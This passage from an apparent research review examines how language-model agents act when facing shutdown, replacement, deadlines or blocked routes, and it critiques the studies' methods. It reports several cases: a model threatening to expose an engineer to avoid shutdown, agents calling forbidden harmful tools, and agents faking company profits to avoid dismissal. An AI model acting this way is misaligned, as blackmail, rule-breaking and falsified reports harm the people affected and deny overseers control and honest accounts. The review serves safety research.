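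Gemini's switch to defection is closer to the logic of terminal investment than haste or giving up is. A player that defects gains more now but loses later cooperation, which would be worth keeping in a longer game. But defecting takes no more effort than cooperating, so the switch shows that Gemini discounts the future correctly, not that it works harder. Each tournament ran only once.

The result also doesn't show where the response came from. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorised knowledge would be of limited use against unfamiliar opponents and uncertain endings, and Gemini's written explanations do refer to the chance of the game ending. But game theory textbooks commonly teach that players should defect when a game is unlikely to continue, so a model could have learned this from people without being rewarded for applying it.

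### Models released since

Much of this evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced, and the haste seems to have faded quickly. In its March 2026 post, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, the next large model after Sonnet 4.5, "largely removed that behavior", so the developers could drop the resets and run agents in one continuous session. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the behaviour as gone. Neither gives measurements or explains what changed in training. A trait that disappears from one model to the next is unlikely to be a general consequence of training agents on reward.

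In its guide to Fable 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic warns developers to expect single requests that run for many minutes and autonomous runs that last for hours. Anthropic also says the model can keep working productively for days. Cognition, which had complained about the shortcuts, now trusts Fable 5 to work through the night, according to *Working at the frontier*, a promotional customer story from Anthropic.

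Some of this sensitivity may remain. According to a summary of the Fable 5 guide on jc-aiwiki, developers should not show the model how many tokens it has left. If a harness has to display the number, they should add a note that the model has ample context and should not stop, summarise or suggest a new session because of the limit. The summary also includes a report that, deep in a long session, the model occasionally ends its turn by announcing its next step without taking it. This lapse may be unrelated to any limit, since the summary gives no evidence that the model was short of tokens at the time.

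Hiding the token count from an agent removes a misleading cue, but also the information the agent needs to plan for a real limit. An agent told it has plenty of context may start a long task just before its context window fills.

The agents described so far risked an unfinished task or a lost deal. Other experiments, including PropensityBench, put agents under more hostile pressure, such as deadlines that come with threats.

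## Language-model agents threatened with replacement or shutdown

An agent that breaks a rule when it faces shutdown resembles an animal that drops its caution because it will soon die. *Existential Indifference* (Mao, 2026) recounts a case in which researchers gave language models simulated office jobs. The models faced imminent shutdown and had compromising information about the engineer responsible. In 96% of runs, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the engineer unless the shutdown was called off.

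The model tried to keep itself running, which is closer to an animal's restraint or escape than to terminal investment. Most experiments that threaten agents are poor comparisons with terminal investment for the same reason, because the agent can prevent its replacement or shutdown.

### Opposite reasons for breaking a rule

Suppose that breaking a rule brings an agent an immediate reward of g, which may be negative, and changes its chance of continuing from p to q. If V is the reward it can expect after continuing, breaking the rule pays when

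g + (q − p)V > 0

Breaking rules often endangers an agent's future, because people may stop an agent they catch. If breaking a rule brings 3 units of reward but lowers the chance of continuing from 0.9 to 0.6, the agent gains overall only when V, the value of continuing, is below 10. An agent with little future left therefore has less reason to follow the rules, as terminal investment would predict.

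This reverses when the agent can escape the threat. If breaking the rule loses the agent 3 units but raises its chance of continuing from 0.2 to 0.8, the agent benefits on average only when V is above 5. An agent with less to look forward to should therefore be less willing to break the rule. To tell the two motives apart, researchers would have to vary how much the agent stands to gain by continuing, not just whether someone threatens it.

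### Deadlines and threats in PropensityBench

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested deadlines separately from threats to the agent. It gave 12 models 979 scenarios, each with six kinds of pressure. In every scenario, the agent had a task and two simulated tools that could supposedly complete it. The instructions permitted one tool and forbade the other, which would cause serious harm in areas such as computer security or biology.

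Every call to the permitted tool failed and returned an error attributing the failure to the underlying system, not the agent. The agent had up to 12 turns before any pressure began, and up to 12 more after each of 12 increasingly urgent messages. The run ended when the agent used the forbidden tool or the last round was over.

On average, models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios before the first message and in 46.9% by the end. The second figure counts every scenario in which a model had used the tool at any point, so it would have risen even if the messages had no effect. An agent with a steady 5% chance of using the tool in each of the 13 rounds would reach 49%. Failed attempts also accumulated as the messages became more urgent, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to pressure. To separate the two effects, researchers would need runs with the same failures but neutral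 messages.

| Kind of pressure | Example at the highest intensity | Scenarios with a forbidden choice |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | The company is close to bankruptcy | 49.0% |
| Weak oversight | The agent will almost certainly not be caught | 48.2% |
| Scarce resources | Less than 1% of computing power remains | 48.2% |
| Time | Less than an hour remains | 46.4% |
| Self-preservation | Replacement of the agent is imminent | 45.3% |
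| Power | The agent can gain influence over nearly the whole organisation | 42.8% |

Threats to the agent had less effect than threats to the company's finances, and only slightly more than an offer of power. If nearness to the end were the main cause, time pressure or threats to the agent should have had an especially large effect, and neither did. The forbidden tool's name mattered more than the kind of pressure. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warnings about it, the average rose from 46.9% to 64.2%.

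The averages leave out some differences between models. GPT-4o used the forbidden tool in 36% of scenarios that threatened its own operation and in 55% of those with weak oversight. The chance of getting away with it seems to have influenced this model more than the threat of replacement did.

The deadline applied to the task, and the threats to the agent's operation depended largely on its failure to finish, so neither made the agent's end inevitable. It could expect to meet the deadline or save itself by using the forbidden tool.

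The forbidden choices also came early. On average, models made 35% of them before any message, 23% after the first and mildest message, and only 1.4% after the last. Part of this decline is unavoidable, because runs in which the agent readily broke the rule had already ended. But the results for GPT-4o imply that the rate of forbidden choices also fell among runs still going, from about 11% after the first message to 6% after the sixth and 4% after the twelfth. These figures combine all six kinds of pressure, so a late surge under deadlines alone could be missed.

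### When the permitted route is blocked

Agents may break rules because they have run out of permitted ways to finish a task, even if nothing threatens the agents themselves. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) describe an agent that had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without flying. It searched the rail routes and found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late. After several more attempts, it reasoned that the traveller's arrival had to come first and decided to book a flight as an exception. When the same impossible request was worded without urgency, the agent declined it.

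They tested agents on travel planning, web tasks, other tool use and a medical scenario. The table shows the average share of applicable rules each agent followed and how often it reached its goal. Where the rules made the goal impossible, a justified refusal counted as success.

| Model | Rules kept, low pressure | Rules kept, high pressure | Goals reached, low pressure | Goals reached, high pressure |
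|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |

Jiang and Tang conclude that agents strategically trade safety for success. GPT-4o fits this description, but three of the five models broke more rules and reached fewer goals. The high-pressure tasks may have been harder for them.

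In another version, the researchers shielded the agent's planning component from urgent messages and failed attempts. The fall in rule-keeping was then 44% smaller for Gemini but only 12% for GPT-4o, so exposure to pressure seems to explain part of the fall.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested separately how blocking the permitted route and raising the stakes affected whether agents took a shortcut. They ran ten models on seven computer-administration tasks, each in eight versions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The rules forbade the shortcut in most versions, and agents took it in 5.1% of all runs. Blocking the permitted route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the matched baseline. Emphasising that success was critical had no comparable effect.

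This makes it more likely that the failing tool accounts for much of the rule-breaking in PropensityBench, although the two benchmarks use different tasks and models. Two of the tasks in *Instrumental Choices* do involve a scheduled termination. In one, the agent must submit its analyses before the computer it is using goes out of service, but it can ask for an extension, so it has a permitted way to delay the termination.

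### Faked profits and "inner thoughts"

In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) made the threat to the agent more explicit. They told a model that it was a company's financial manager and that the board would replace it if the company made consecutive losses. They also told it, in a note marked as secret, that nobody would monitor what it did to the raw data. The model then prepared five annual reports in turn, for two years of profit followed by three years of loss.

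Four models each did this five times. They reported the profitable years accurately in all 20 runs, but faked a profit in 7 runs in the first loss-making year, 10 in the second and 14 in the third. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro later reasoned, "I had to, or I would have been decommissioned."

The increase looks like a response to approaching dismissal, but with only five runs per model, a single run changes a model's rate by 20 percentage points. The increase could also come from models keeping later reports consistent with one they had already faked. The profitable years are a poor control because there was no loss to hide. A better control would include losses but no threat of dismissal.

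In another test, the models were told that acting unfairly would also lead to dismissal. GLM-4.5 then stopped faking reports, while Gemini faked them in all five runs. GLM-4.5's change is consistent with an agent trying to keep its position, though five runs are weak evidence for that as well.

Lu and colleagues then built a benchmark of 1,000 cases in which an agent must choose between acting legally and ethically at the risk of shutdown, and harming society to survive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the cases, with instructions that the harmful choice should preserve the agent and be hard to detect, so shutdown was avoidable by design.

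The most dramatic results come from asking models for two answers, one with "superficial thoughts" to show users and one with "true inner thoughts" that nobody would know. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9% of its superficial answers and 92.7% of its inner ones, while one Qwen model showed the reverse pattern, with 25.3% and 1.3%. The model writes both answers as text, and the prompt encourages different answers, so the supposedly private one is no more direct a view of the model's decision-making than the public one.

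When the researchers asked three small models for a single answer, the rate of harmful choices was much lower.

| Model | "Superficial" answer | "Inner" answer | Single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1% | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16.3% | 45.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.1% | 14.0% | 6.3% |

Asking for two answers seems to produce much of the harmful behaviour by itself. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed way to reveal a model's real thoughts. The single-answer rates are a better guide to what these models would choose, though the questions are still hypothetical.

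### Newer models told to stop

More recent models mostly stop when an authorised person tells them to. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests at different points in recorded sessions of software work. They tested seven models, including Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3, in 63,000 trials. The models could check a digital signature to confirm who had sent the request. They failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one coding benchmark, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on the second benchmark.

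In an earlier version of that benchmark without signatures, Fable 5's rate was 23%, compared with zero when it could check them. Ignoring an unverified message can be sensible, because it may come from an attacker. Any test of how agents respond to an approaching end must therefore make sure they believe the notice.

A few agents treated the request to stop as a deadline. After being told to stop because it had used 95% of its token budget, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Such responses are the closest these experiments come to a last-minute rush, but the reported percentages imply only about 15 of them in all 63,000 trials. Kimi was also ignoring an instruction, and nothing suggests that it used up a reserve it would otherwise have kept.

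Agents that carried on seem to have done so more to finish the task than to keep themselves running. Agents complied most often when they were told that the task had been cancelled and their changes would not be used. Cancellation removes the reason to finish the work, but an agent that wanted to keep running would still have a reason to resist. However, the messages differed in other ways, and the cancellation notice did not explicitly order the agent to shut down. On the first coding benchmark, Biyani and colleagues found that non-compliance rose from 0.3% early in the sessions to 1.2% late in them, partly because more agents said they had nearly finished. On the second, non-compliance was highest near the middle and lower at the end.

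### An ending the agent cannot affect

A brief search of work published in 2026 found no experiment in which researchers told a working language-model agent about an ending it could not affect and measured how its effort changed. In related work, Mao argues that advanced AI should be indifferent to its own continuation, and scored 600 texts by several models for language expressing this indifference. The scores measured only wording, and the models had no reserve of time, tokens or goodwill to spend or save.

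Researchers could run the missing test by adapting the method of ShutdownMod. They could insert a message telling one group of agents that the run will stop after five more steps whatever they do, and give a second group the same message with 200 steps instead of five. The permitted tools would have to work, and each agent would need a reserve, such as a limited number of calls to an expensive tool. If the agents with five steps left used up those calls faster, self-preservation could not explain the difference.
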